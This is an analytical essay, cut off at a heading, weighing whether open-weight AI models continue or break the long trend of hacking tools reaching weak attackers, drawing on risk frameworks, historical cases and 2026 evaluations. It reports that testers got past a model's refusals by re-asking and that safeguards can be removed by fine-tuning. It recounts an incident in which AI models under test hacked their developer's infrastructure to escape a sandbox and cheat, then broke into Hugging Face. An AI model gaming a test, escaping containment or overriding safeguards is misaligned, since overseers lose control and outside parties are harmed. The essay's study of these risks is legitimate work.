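# Open-weight AI models and cyberattacks: do they change who can attack, or continue an older trend?

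## What marginal risk means and what would count as changing the trend

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, such as a chat website or a programming interface. Both kinds can now find flaws in software and carry out parts of a cyberattack. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

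Hacking tools were getting easier to obtain long before open-weight AI models appeared. For decades, weak attackers, meaning those with little skill, money, time or infrastructure, have used programs that more capable people wrote. The dispute is over whether open-weight models continue this trend, speed it up, or create a different kind of threat.

### Open weights and closed services

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers who publish them usually withhold the training data and code. For this reason, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most such releases in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models, while Anthropic's Claude models are closed.

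Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. A hosting site can take the model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can pass it on. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in its 2024 report on openly available weights that the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed to escape any one party's control. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later.

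By default, the developer also cannot see what people do with the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between running a model on one's own machine, on a general cloud service, and on a platform that specialises in hosting models. The operator of a specialised platform knows which models its customers run, so some monitoring remains possible there.

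The third difference concerns safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to stop misuse. Filters, monitoring and bans depend on controlling access to the model, and an open release gives up that control. Only the refusals trained into the weights remain in a downloaded copy, and users can remove those by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples. Sometimes users don't even need to fine-tune. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

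How much this helps a weak attacker is less clear. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary users don't need to remove the safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result. But they also observe that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect misuse of frontier open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. A weak attacker can rent the computing power, though the provider could then notice the misuse. Closed models' safeguards can also be bypassed. Users get round refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written for that purpose, and some developers sell fine-tuning access that can weaken the safeguards.

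### What an attack consists of

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maker does not yet know about. Once the maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the fix. The patch gap is the time between a security fix becoming public and users receiving it.

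An exploit is only one part of an attack. A gang that uses ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, has to find a target, get in (through an exploit, a stolen password or a deceptive email), spread from the first machine to the ones that matter, steal or lock the data, and get paid without getting caught. Analysts often use a finer division, the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which sorts attackers' methods into fourteen tactics. Researchers build cyber ranges to test how much of an attack a model can manage unaided. These are simulated networks in which a model or a person tries to carry out a whole attack, which on one of AISI's ranges has 32 steps.

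An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does. If an attacker who reaches any of the five stages has a 50% chance of completing it, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A tool that guarantees getting in doubles that to about 6%. But if the attacker has a 1% chance of collecting the money, the same tool raises the overall chance from about 0.06% to only about 0.13%.

### Counting what a release adds

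Marginal risk is the harm that an open release adds, compared with a stated alternative:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm under the alternative*

"Marginal" here means additional, not small. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, and notes that a release may increase or decrease a given risk. A release would decrease the risk of cyberattack if defenders gained more from the model than attackers did.

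The baseline for measuring marginal risk might be a world with only the older hacking tools, one in which attackers can also use closed models, or one in which comparable open models are already in circulation. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk in all three. The agency added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not by itself make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

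Expected harm itself needs breaking down. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build it from four factors, which in the simplest form multiply:

*expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack*

Their full method gives each factor a range of values and uses a computer to sample repeatedly from those ranges, producing a spread of possible yearly harm for each type of attack they model. An invented example shows how marginal risk depends on the baseline, even when the new model and the attackers stay the same. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make ten attempts a year, and each success does $50,000 of damage. With older tools, 1% of attempts succeed, causing $5 million of harm a year. With closed models, whose safeguards block some requests,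 1.8% succeed, causing $9 million. With a new open model, 2% succeed, causing $10 million. The release then has a marginal risk of $5 million against older tools and $1 million against closed models. If an equally good open model is already out, the marginal risk is zero.

The choice of baseline affects real assessments too. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2026) compared the resulting model with others. It fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3, but it might have added a little capability in biology beyond existing open models. The researchers concluded that the net new harm was limited, but anyone comparing the model only with o3 would have found none. Which baseline is right is also disputed.

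Marginal risk depends partly on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model matching it. AISI values this lag because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to prepare.

It also matters whether the result is stated as a percentage or as an amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for amounts, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Cybercrime is like heart attacks in that the existing harm is already large. Murray and colleagues cite estimates of its damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a release that increased it by 1% would add billions of dollars in damage.

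### The six-step framework

Few studies of open models have done this subtraction in full. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps that a complete analysis would need. They adapted the steps from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how.

To assess marginal risk, an analyst first identifies the type of misuse, the method and the attacker, since a lone hacker and a state agency have different means. The analyst then considers the risk that exists without open models. Criminals already send many deceptive emails, so showing that a model can write one does not by itself show that it adds risk. Third, the analyst considers existing defences. A spam filter, for instance, may stop a message whether a person or a model wrote it.

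In the fourth step, the analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk by asking whether the model does something that existing tools did not, or overwhelms a defence that used to hold. The analyst can also compare the model with a closed release of the same model, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed means safe, since the safeguards on closed models fail too. The fifth step is to assess how easy it is to defend against whatever is new. Defences change in response to attacks, and models can help improve them, for example by extending the reach of fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed inputs to expose its flaws. Last, the analyst writes down the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve, how cheap they will become to run and how quickly attackers will adopt them.

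Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete study may be right in what it covers, but cannot on its own establish that open models add to the risk. In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the marginal risk low for automated vulnerability finding but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, so the method does not always lead to a reassuring answer. Both judgements date from February 2024 and concern the models of that time. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still found that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with older tools and closed models.

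Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their framework. It gives no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and it leaves out what society loses when a developer decides not to release. An analyst could follow all six steps, find a real increase in risk, and still not know whether to publish the weights. The framework also covers only risks that somebody has already thought of, which is a problem when a technology's capabilities are growing quickly. Finally, it can show that several parties need to act together, but it can't make them do so. In security, those parties might be a model's developer, the companies that host it, and the makers of the software it can break.

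### Continuation, acceleration and break

Marginal risk describes a single release, so even a careful series of marginal-risk assessments could miss a change in the trend across many releases. Bengio and colleagues warn that increases that look acceptable release by release can compound into a substantial increase in total risk. To detect a change in the trend, observers have to track actual attacks.

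Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's results that a model brings over the best alternative. The three available measures correspond roughly to the kinds of uplift that Murray and colleagues describe. Volume uplift means attackers can launch more attacks, efficacy uplift means each attack is more likely to succeed, and target uplift means attackers can go after larger, richer or better-defended victims. They rate attackers on a scale from OC1, amateur attempts, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. Their scenarios include ransomware at OC3 and infrastructure disruption at OC4.

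| Outcome | Number of attacks | Kind of attacker | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Grows at about the pace of the years before capable open models | Weak attackers go on adopting experts' methods, after about the usual delay | What one weak attacker can do stays within the old range |
| Acceleration | Grows clearly faster than before, and keeps doing so | More weak attackers take part, and they adopt experts' methods sooner | Total harm rises faster, mainly because there are more successful attacks |
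| Break | May or may not rise | Weak attackers repeatedly carry out operations that only well-resourced groups could manage before | One weak attacker can do harm on the scale of a well-resourced group |

The number of attacks alone is not enough to distinguish an acceleration from a break. An increase in clumsy phishing emails would be an acceleration, however large. If a few amateurs each shut down part of a power grid, that would be a break, even if the total number of attacks fell that year. The table includes the word "repeatedly" because a single spectacular case may be due more to luck or a badly defended victim than to any tool.

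The trend also doesn't show how much open weights contributed to it. Suppose attacks double in the year after a strong open release, but most of the new attackers are using jailbroken closed models. Attacks would have accelerated, but open weights would have contributed little. Conversely, if each generation of hacking tools has added about the same amount of harm, and open-weight models add that much too, the trend continues at its old pace even though the marginal risk of releasing them, measured against the older tools, is large.

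## The case that open models continue an older trend

In July 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA published its report on models with openly available weights. The report's *Public Safety* chapter gives cyberattacks only a few paragraphs. In them, NTIA observed that attack tools and exploits had for years been getting easier for "lower-resourced adversaries" to obtain. It inferred that AI models might continue existing trends rather than drastically change cybersecurity.

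The inference takes up a single sentence and leaves some steps unstated. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. For years, attack tools and exploits have been getting easier for weak attackers to obtain.
2. That spread did not drastically change the state of cybersecurity.
3. Open-weight models spread the ability to attack in much the same way as the older tools did.
4. So open-weight models will probably not change the state of cybersecurity drastically either.

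NTIA stated the first premise and the conclusion. The second premise is a claim about history, which we can check against past cases. The third is about what kind of thing a model is, and NTIA gave it some support by pointing out that attackers could already find free alternatives online. These included closed models that detect software flaws and Metasploit, a program that packages ready-made exploits for anyone to run.

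The agency concluded that the marginal risk was unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skills. It expected the biggest near-term gains in phishing and other social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). It thought fine-tuning would help most where attackers ran operations often enough to have plenty of training data, which rules out most weak attackers. It also suggested that hackers might not want to invest time and money in using open models to update their existing tools.

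Elsewhere in the chapter, NTIA was more worried, warning that wide distribution of models could increase the scale of malicious activity until law enforcement could no longer respond effectively. A footnote quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which in January 2024 expected that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities would still require human expertise in the near term, so only attackers who were already capable would benefit. But the Centre saw a "realistic possibility" that shortages of expertise, equipment, time and money would matter less as better models spread.

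NTIA also had little evidence. Its only example of an open model used in a real attack was Meta's Llama 2, which may have helped criminals download employees' login details. The passage is best read as a guess about the models of mid-2024 and their near successors. Whether it also holds for much stronger models depends on the second and third premises.

### How attack tools spread before AI

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people committed most computer crime, using tools they built themselves. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how this changed. As the web brought more people online, newcomers began attacking with programs that others had written and that they barely understood. Established hackers called them script kiddies, or "skids". A market then developed for attack tools, but the tools were hard to use,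 and sellers spent much of their time helping customers configure them. Eventually sellers could make more money by running the tools for customers and selling the results. In this model, called cybercrime as a service, one group breaks into networks and sells the access, another rents out botnets (collections of hijacked machines), and low-paid staff with almost no technical skill do the routine work.

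Individual exploits have followed a similar path. According to *Attributing Hacks* (2016), a paper on website attacks, a skilled hacker who discovers an exploit usually keeps it private while vulnerable sites are plentiful. Once they run short, the hacker sells the exploit or publishes it to gain a reputation. It then goes into popular kits, and script kiddies use it on the remaining sites. On this account, less skilled attackers get experts' methods only after the experts have taken the best targets. A model that could write a new exploit on request would remove this delay.

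Free tools sped up this diffusion from the 1990s on. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a scanner that probed networks for known weaknesses. Farmer and Venema wanted administrators to find the weaknesses first, but critics warned that the tool would let amateurs break into machines they could not have cracked alone. Metasploit, released in 2003, went further by putting many exploits behind one interface, so a user could choose an exploit and a target and run the attack. Security professionals use it to test their clients' defences, and criminals can use it too.

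Exploit kits required even less of the user. A kit runs on a website, checks each visitor's browser for known flaws and attacks automatically if it finds one. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec remembers one kit, Blackhole, as "rented for pocket change", and a later one, Angler, as attacking browsers on an industrial scale. Customers needed access to the kit, a supply of visitors and a way to make money from infected machines, but they didn't have to know how to write an exploit.

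Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, explains the mechanism behind the second premise. Each wave of cheap attacks felt unprecedented, and each receded when software makers changed the environment enough to make the attacks uneconomic. Unix machines once shipped with many network services open to anyone, until default firewalls blocked them. Browser makers dropped the Java and Flash plug-ins that exploit kits targeted. Windows gained protections that made exploits less reliable and more expensive to write. Criminals who had stolen card numbers from the tills of Target, Home Depot and other retailers found less to steal once chip cards and better encryption arrived. Attackers then moved to what was still exposed, such as the scripting features that businesses depend on.

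Elze is recalling a career in the trade and offers no measurements. Even if defenders always catch up eventually, attackers can do a great deal of damage first. Retailers, for example, lost card data for years before the change that protected them.

Rented ransomware fits the second premise less well. A developer maintains the malicious program and the payment site, and customers known as affiliates break into victims' networks and hand over a share of the ransom. Exploit kits had helped criminals break in, but rented ransomware helped them lock the data and get paid, which let many more crews make a business of attacking whole companies. In May 2021, criminals using one such service, DarkSide, got into Colonial Pipeline's network with a stolen password and led the company to shut down a pipeline that carried almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. This wider access to ransomware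 comes close to a break from the older trend, although affiliates are often experienced criminals.

Leaks are the hardest cases to fit into a smooth trend. Mirai was malicious software that took over cameras and home routers by trying their factory-set passwords, then used them to flood websites with traffic. Three young men in the United States wrote it, and one of them published the source code at the end of September 2016. Three weeks later, a Mirai botnet disabled Dyn, a company that directed traffic for many large websites, making Twitter, Netflix and other services unreachable for many Americans for hours. Copycats later built many variants. The leak multiplied the number of people who could run such attacks, but Mirai had produced some of the largest floods on record before the code was public.

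EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had issued a fix. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted British hospitals. In June, the NotPetya attack also used it and caused billions of dollars of damage. Both attacks were sudden and severe, but the US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. The leak gave one state's exploit to two others, and ordinary criminals used it too, but in the table's terms it did not raise weak attackers to the level of states.

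The historical record is mixed. Scanners, Metasploit and crime services spread over years, as their makers improved them and users learned what they were good for. Exploit kits followed the same pattern but spread faster. Mirai and EternalBlue look like jumps, because each was published as a finished attack that anyone could use, and major incidents followed within weeks. An open-weight release resembles a leak in that the model becomes public in a single day and can't be withdrawn. But it is more like Metasploit than EternalBlue, because it provides a general ability that people still have to learn to direct.

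### What happens when an exploit becomes public

Researchers have directly measured jumps in attacks on individual vulnerabilities. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) recounts the work of Bilge and Dumitras, who searched data from 11 million computers for attacks on undisclosed flaws. They found 18 such flaws. The attacks had gone on for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

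That number is the top of the range, and it describes flaws that somebody had already found worth attacking. It also reflects several causes, since attackers learn from a disclosure that a flaw exists, often get a fix they can study, and may later get working exploit code. Still, it shows how much the number of attacks on a flaw can depend on who knows about it.

Few vulnerabilities get public exploit code. Householder and colleagues, whose results appear in the same review, examined 75,807 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and found exploit code for 3,164, about 4%. Half of that code appeared within two days of disclosure, but some came out much later, so the average was 91 days. Charrier and Weiner, also in the review, studied 138 vulnerabilities that were disclosed in 2023 and that attackers are known to have used. Ninety-seven had been zero-days, and the average time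 to exploitation was five days. Charrier and Weiner caution that the dates are rough because few victims publish the day an attack began.

These figures partly support the case for continuation, because attackers were already exploiting vulnerabilities within days in 2023, when open models could do little hacking. AI therefore isn't necessarily the cause of fast exploitation in 2026. Elze also says from experience that public demonstrations of exploits, better tools and a larger research community had been shortening the interval for years.

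*Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) tracked attempts to exploit a critical flaw in web software. It used a network telescope, a block of internet addresses monitored for unsolicited traffic. Scanning rose rapidly after the flaw was disclosed, and the same attack code appeared repeatedly, which suggests that the attacks were scripted. The scanning machines were spread around the world, but the code they sent pointed back to a small set of server locations. Relatively few operators may therefore be behind many attacks, so a rise in attack volume doesn't by itself show that more people have become attackers.

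Jumps of this size can coexist with a steady overall trend because each involves one flaw among tens of thousands, and most flaws never lead to one. These studies can show that publicity makes attacks happen sooner and more often, but none of them measures damage, so they can't show how much total harm a generation of tools has added.

### Why attackers ignore most vulnerabilities

A model that makes exploits easier to produce would not necessarily lead to more attacks, because attackers use only a fraction of the flaws already available to them. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) summarises several independent studies that found this low usage even after correcting for attacks that observers miss. A handful of the flaws that attackers do use account for the vast majority of attacks. Exploit kits drove millions of attacks while carrying only three or four exploits each, and attackers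 in general could go as long as 600 days before refreshing their methods.

The market for exploits is similarly selective. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) counted 89 exploits in the packages sold on a criminal market it calls RuMarket. They targeted 57 different flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle products. Exploit kits introduced many exploits when they entered the market in 2011. Later kits carried fewer but more reliable exploits, which their makers seem to have picked from those that had first sold individually.

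Economics explains much of this. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley pointed out that an attacker who targets millions of people has to cover the cost of trying all of them, so an attack that would be profitable against some victims can still lose money overall. Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams added the cost of building an exploit, which is large and comes before any income. An attacker whose old exploit still works on enough machines has little reason to pay for a new one.

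Suppose the owner of an exploit kit attracts 100,000 visitors a month and earns $1 from each infected machine. The current exploits infect 30% of visitors. A new exploit would cost $20,000 to develop and raise the infection rate to 35%, bringing in another $5,000 a month. It would take four months to pay for itself, and browser makers might fix the flaw before then, so the owner waits.

This supports NTIA's suspicion that hackers may not bother to retool, but only while exploits are expensive. If a model cut the cost of the new exploit to $500, the owner would earn it back in three days. The theory that explains why attackers left so many flaws alone in the 2010s also predicts that they will use more of them when development gets cheap. How many more depends on the other costs. Elze argues that the flaws that matter are the ones attackers can reach in a real attack at a price they will pay,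 and that many ransomware crews need no new exploit because they can buy a stolen password or send a phishing email.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas collected 97,895 threads mentioning AI from forums used by criminals, covering the period from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. Two researchers read 3,203 of them closely. Hughes and colleagues found plenty of curiosity about AI but little disruption. Beginners mostly got more out of ready-made scripts than out of AI coding tools, and the people who did benefit from AI could usually program already. Forum members complained that jailbreaks for the leading closed models stopped working within days. Some turned to open models they could run themselves, but these were slower and generally much worse. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability.

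Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that forum posts are imperfect evidence, because people whose methods work may keep quiet about them. They reply that sellers of criminal tools would have good reason to advertise a real advance, and that members did talk openly about AI where it was helping, such as in spam and social media bots. The main sample also ended months before the strongest open models of 2026 came out. It shows that criminals did not rush to rebuild their methods around weak models, which is what the economic argument would predict.

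### Kapoor and colleagues on finding vulnerabilities

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to only one use of open models, automated vulnerability detection, and found that the marginal risk was low. They left the creation of malicious software for a separate analysis, and complained that researchers often lump such threats together.

Attackers had an advantage over defenders before AI, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works while a defender has to worry about all of them. Sophisticated attackers have long used fuzzers and Metasploit to automate part of the search for flaws. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their defences so that one failure does not expose everything.

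Kapoor and colleagues looked for evidence that open models made a difference, but knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with one. Sellers advertised such tools on the dark web, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models.

Their comparison with closed models focused on what a developer can detect. They gave ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 code from Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, that contained a recently disclosed flaw. Both models detected that the code copied data without checking that it would fit in the space reserved for it. A criminal might make the same request as the engineer responsible for the code, so the developer of a closed model can see the request without knowing whether to block it. Keeping a model closed may therefore prevent less misuse than it seems to.

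Kapoor and colleagues expected models to strengthen defence, as earlier automated tools had. Besides the work on fuzzers, they pointed to Google, which was using a language model to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, so they should gain more from analysing signals at machine speed.

The sixth step lists the assumptions: defenders will continue to have better access to the most advanced detection tools, including ones based on open models; they will invest in using these tools; and the balance between offence and defence will not change dramatically as models improve.

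The first two assumptions can be checked, and some evidence bears on them. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that large US companies with early access to a powerful closed model more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian companies that had no access. It is harder to tell whether defenders in general have kept such a lead. The third assumption, that better models will not upset the balance, comes close to assuming the answer, because accepting it means accepting most of the case for continuation. The analysis holds up well as an assessment of Llama 2 and its contemporaries, but as a forecast it depends on this third assumption, which is now disputed.

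### Lambert's argument and its revision

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could find software flaws and build exploits for them with little human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme for defenders called Project Glasswing. Many people feared what would happen when an open-weight model caught up. Nathan Lambert argued that week that the fear was excessive, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects.

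Lambert noted that commentators had predicted disaster from openly available models when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that both alarms had passed. Lambert also argued that far more people could download a model of Mythos's class than could afford to use it, guessing that one might have around eight trillion parameters and need something like 100 high-end Nvidia chips to run, at about $10,000 a day. In Lambert's view, an open release would give the best attackers better tools but would not amount to "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

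Lambert offered these numbers as rough estimates and admitted large uncertainty about how much special expertise had gone into Mythos and how bad the world's software was. He also conceded that this alarm was better founded than the earlier ones, and that hacking ability might be a red line beyond which releasing weights became morally doubtful.

The cost argument weakened quickly. In late August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3-flash, a light version of its open-weight model GLM-5.3. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the blogger jyn (2026) estimates that the hardware to run it at home costs about $5,000 to $15,000, roughly what Lambert had expected an attacker to pay for a single day. The light model is less capable than the full one, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. But if the cost barrier depends on the size of the best model, it protects less each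 time developers build a smaller model with similar skills.

By the autumn, Lambert was making a stronger version of the argument that no longer depended on cost. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, yet more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. Security incidents would clearly have increased, but the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". Lambert also called the opposing view a falsifiable prediction, since its supporters expected open models to cause harm on an unprecedented scale.

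GLM-5.3's release is weaker evidence about the effects of a leak in April than it seems, because defenders had by then spent months working with Mythos. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during their head start. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its limited release was worthwhile, but the order of events isn't in dispute. A calm September would be some evidence that the world could cope with a capable open model after months of preparation, but much weaker evidence that it could cope with the same model arriving without warning. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and build a business on it, and for their victims to go public.

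On October 30, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October", Lambert (2026) revisited the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and noted that cybersecurity was outside Lambert's field. Lambert mainly backed away from the word "fine", which might still be right for readers who already expected a difficult time but undersold the turbulence for others. Lambert now expected the software industry to have to change how it works, at considerable expense, and gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had soberly predicted a new period of instability.

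Lambert still held that an exploit is only one part of an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. Lambert accepted that this could have serious consequences, but noted that an attacker would still have to plant the page somewhere and get people to visit it. Lambert distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder to keep people safe and public infrastructure actually failing, and thought that events had not yet reached the second stage. Attack records from later in the autumn are a better test of that than impressions formed in October.

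NTIA suggested that models might leave the old trend unchanged, but Lambert grants that a strong open model speeds it up and denies only that it creates a new kind of threat. Elze, writing about Mythos in April, also thought that the model "pours gasoline on" a trend defenders were already losing to. By 2026, then, two of the people arguing from history held that models speed up the trend, and the claim that little would change had lost support even among those sceptical of the alarm.

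### Tools and operators

AI agents, meaning models that can run programs, read the results and decide on their next step, do some of the work that older tools leave to the attacker. This is an objection to the third premise, that models spread the ability to attack in the same way as those tools, and listing past tools doesn't answer it. Someone using Metasploit has to choose the exploit, work out why it failed, try another and decide what to do once inside. A weak attacker often gets stuck at those points, even with a good tool. Mosk describes how Mythos, once a user has pointed it at a program, looks through the code for likely weak points, tests which of them are real, and writes up the results with a working exploit. Tasks like this used to take a skilled researcher weeks. Fasano and colleagues report that the open-weight GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits autonomously.

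An agent also differs from older tools because it can do some of the expert work that went into making them. Blackhole's customers had a fixed stock of exploits that lost value as people updated their browsers, and they depended on the kit's makers for more. Someone with a capable agent can ask it to look for another flaw.

The best reply in favour of continuation is that weak attackers have long been able to hire operators. Cybercrime as a service exists because customers did not want to run the tools themselves. On this view, an agent replaces someone the attacker could already have hired, and only the price changes. That fairly describes what the criminal market sells, but hired criminals are scarce. They cheat their customers, turn down jobs that might attract the police, and get arrested. A model has none of these drawbacks, and anyone with enough computing power can run many copies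 at once. A large enough fall in price could open operations to people who could never have paid for them before, which would count as a break by the definitions used here, even though the service was old.

Those who think open models continue an older trend can also argue that an agent that builds exploits replaces only part of the operator's work. According to Hughes and colleagues, the obstacle to growth in many criminal businesses is the dull work of administration, managing customers and turning stolen goods into money while police and service providers try to prevent it. They also describe a hypothetical "crime-gang-in-a-box" that one person could buy and leave running, in which agents would do most of this work too. They accept that something like it could transform cybercrime as thoroughly as the rise of crime services did.

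Even then, they expect limits. People would still have to maintain improvised criminal software because it is unreliable. Owners of these boxes would also compete for the same infected machines, servers and payment channels, and a gang that loses its payment channel earns nothing, however good its exploits are.

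## The case that open models break with the trend

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, some people expected worse than a faster version of the old trend. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if the model reached criminals or hostile states it "would be an actual disaster". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos, because attackers would have zero-day exploits for nearly all the world's software. Lambert quotes both, treating Wiblin's claim as an exaggeration and Mowshowitz's as more reasonable.

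The argument that open models break with the trend became more specific in June, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.3. The argument rests on four claims: that an AI agent supplies judgement and persistence, where older tools supplied only a technique; that one model can help at many stages of an attack; that people who run a model privately escape detection and bans; and that nobody can undo a release.

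### An agent that does the operator's work

The security researcher Joshua Saxe makes the fullest case in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe writes that programmers noticed a change in November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, a closed model that could pursue a goal through a long series of commands. Saxe considers GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model widely accepted as able to do the same. Hacking consists largely of writing code and typing commands, so the ability carries over. Saxe expects attackers to manage teams of agents that break into a network, keep their access and spread to other machines while the person in charge is away. GLM-5.2 also cost roughly half as much to run as the closed models it rivalled, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

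One hacker's files show how much of the judgement in an attack an agent can supply. Uren recounts a June 2026 report by OALABS Research on a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He was careless, even editing his résumé on the hijacked server he attacked from. His prompts were often vague, but the agent checked which services a company had exposed, identified possible flaws, wrote exploit code, confirmed that it had got in and collected the data. OALABS concluded that he didn't need to be an expert as long as he framed his prompts correctly.

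No scanner or exploit kit replaced as much of an attacker's skill. But both models were closed, so the case is evidence about agents rather than open weights. Uren thinks the same man could now get as much automation from Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally, but that is an estimate, not a test result. Uren also says that attackers can't yet simply ask an open model to run a whole campaign, and that it is experts whose work open models are speeding up. GLM-5.2 stalled after about eleven steps of AISI's 32-step range, and the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

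An incident in July 2026 is better evidence of persistence. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safeguards off. To cheat on the test, the models hacked OpenAI's infrastructure to escape their sandbox, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that the models chained together several weaknesses, including previously unknown flaws and leaked login details. No person directed the attack. These models were closed too, and one was a pre-release model more capable than any OpenAI was selling. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expects open models to manage similar attacks before long.

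### Help at many stages

Lambert responded to the alarm over GLM-5.3's Firefox exploit by saying that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Saxe would agree, but draws the opposite conclusion. Saxe divides attacks into theft from individuals, ransomware against organisations and campaigns by states, and argues that no single task is the bottleneck in most of this activity, but that a private agent that helps with many tasks could transform it. Such an agent could run the intrusion, write the malware and the systems that control it, and find zero-days for getting in and for spreading once inside. After fine-tuning, it could also carry on a long confidence scam in convincing language.

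Arithmetic supports Saxe up to a point, because modest help at every stage of an attack can raise the chance of success more than perfect help at one stage. An attacker with a 50% chance of success at each of five stages has about a 3% chance overall. A tool that guarantees success at one stage doubles that to about 6%, while a model that raises the chance at every stage to 70% lifts it to about 17%.

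The result changes if the model can't help with one hard stage. Suppose the attacker has only a 1% chance of collecting the money, and the model improves the attacker's odds only at the other four stages. The overall chance of success then rises from about 0.06% to 0.24%, which is four times as high but still tiny. Lambert's reply therefore holds in a narrower set of cases, where at least one stage is hard for weak attackers, models don't help with it, and nobody sells a way around it. Saxe notes that criminal markets already sell access to networks and ways of moving money.

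Saxe's evidence on agents that work through a whole intrusion comes from Anthropic's reports about criminals and spies who misused Claude, which is also a closed model. Saxe infers that better open models with no safeguards will lead to more of this misuse.

### Private use

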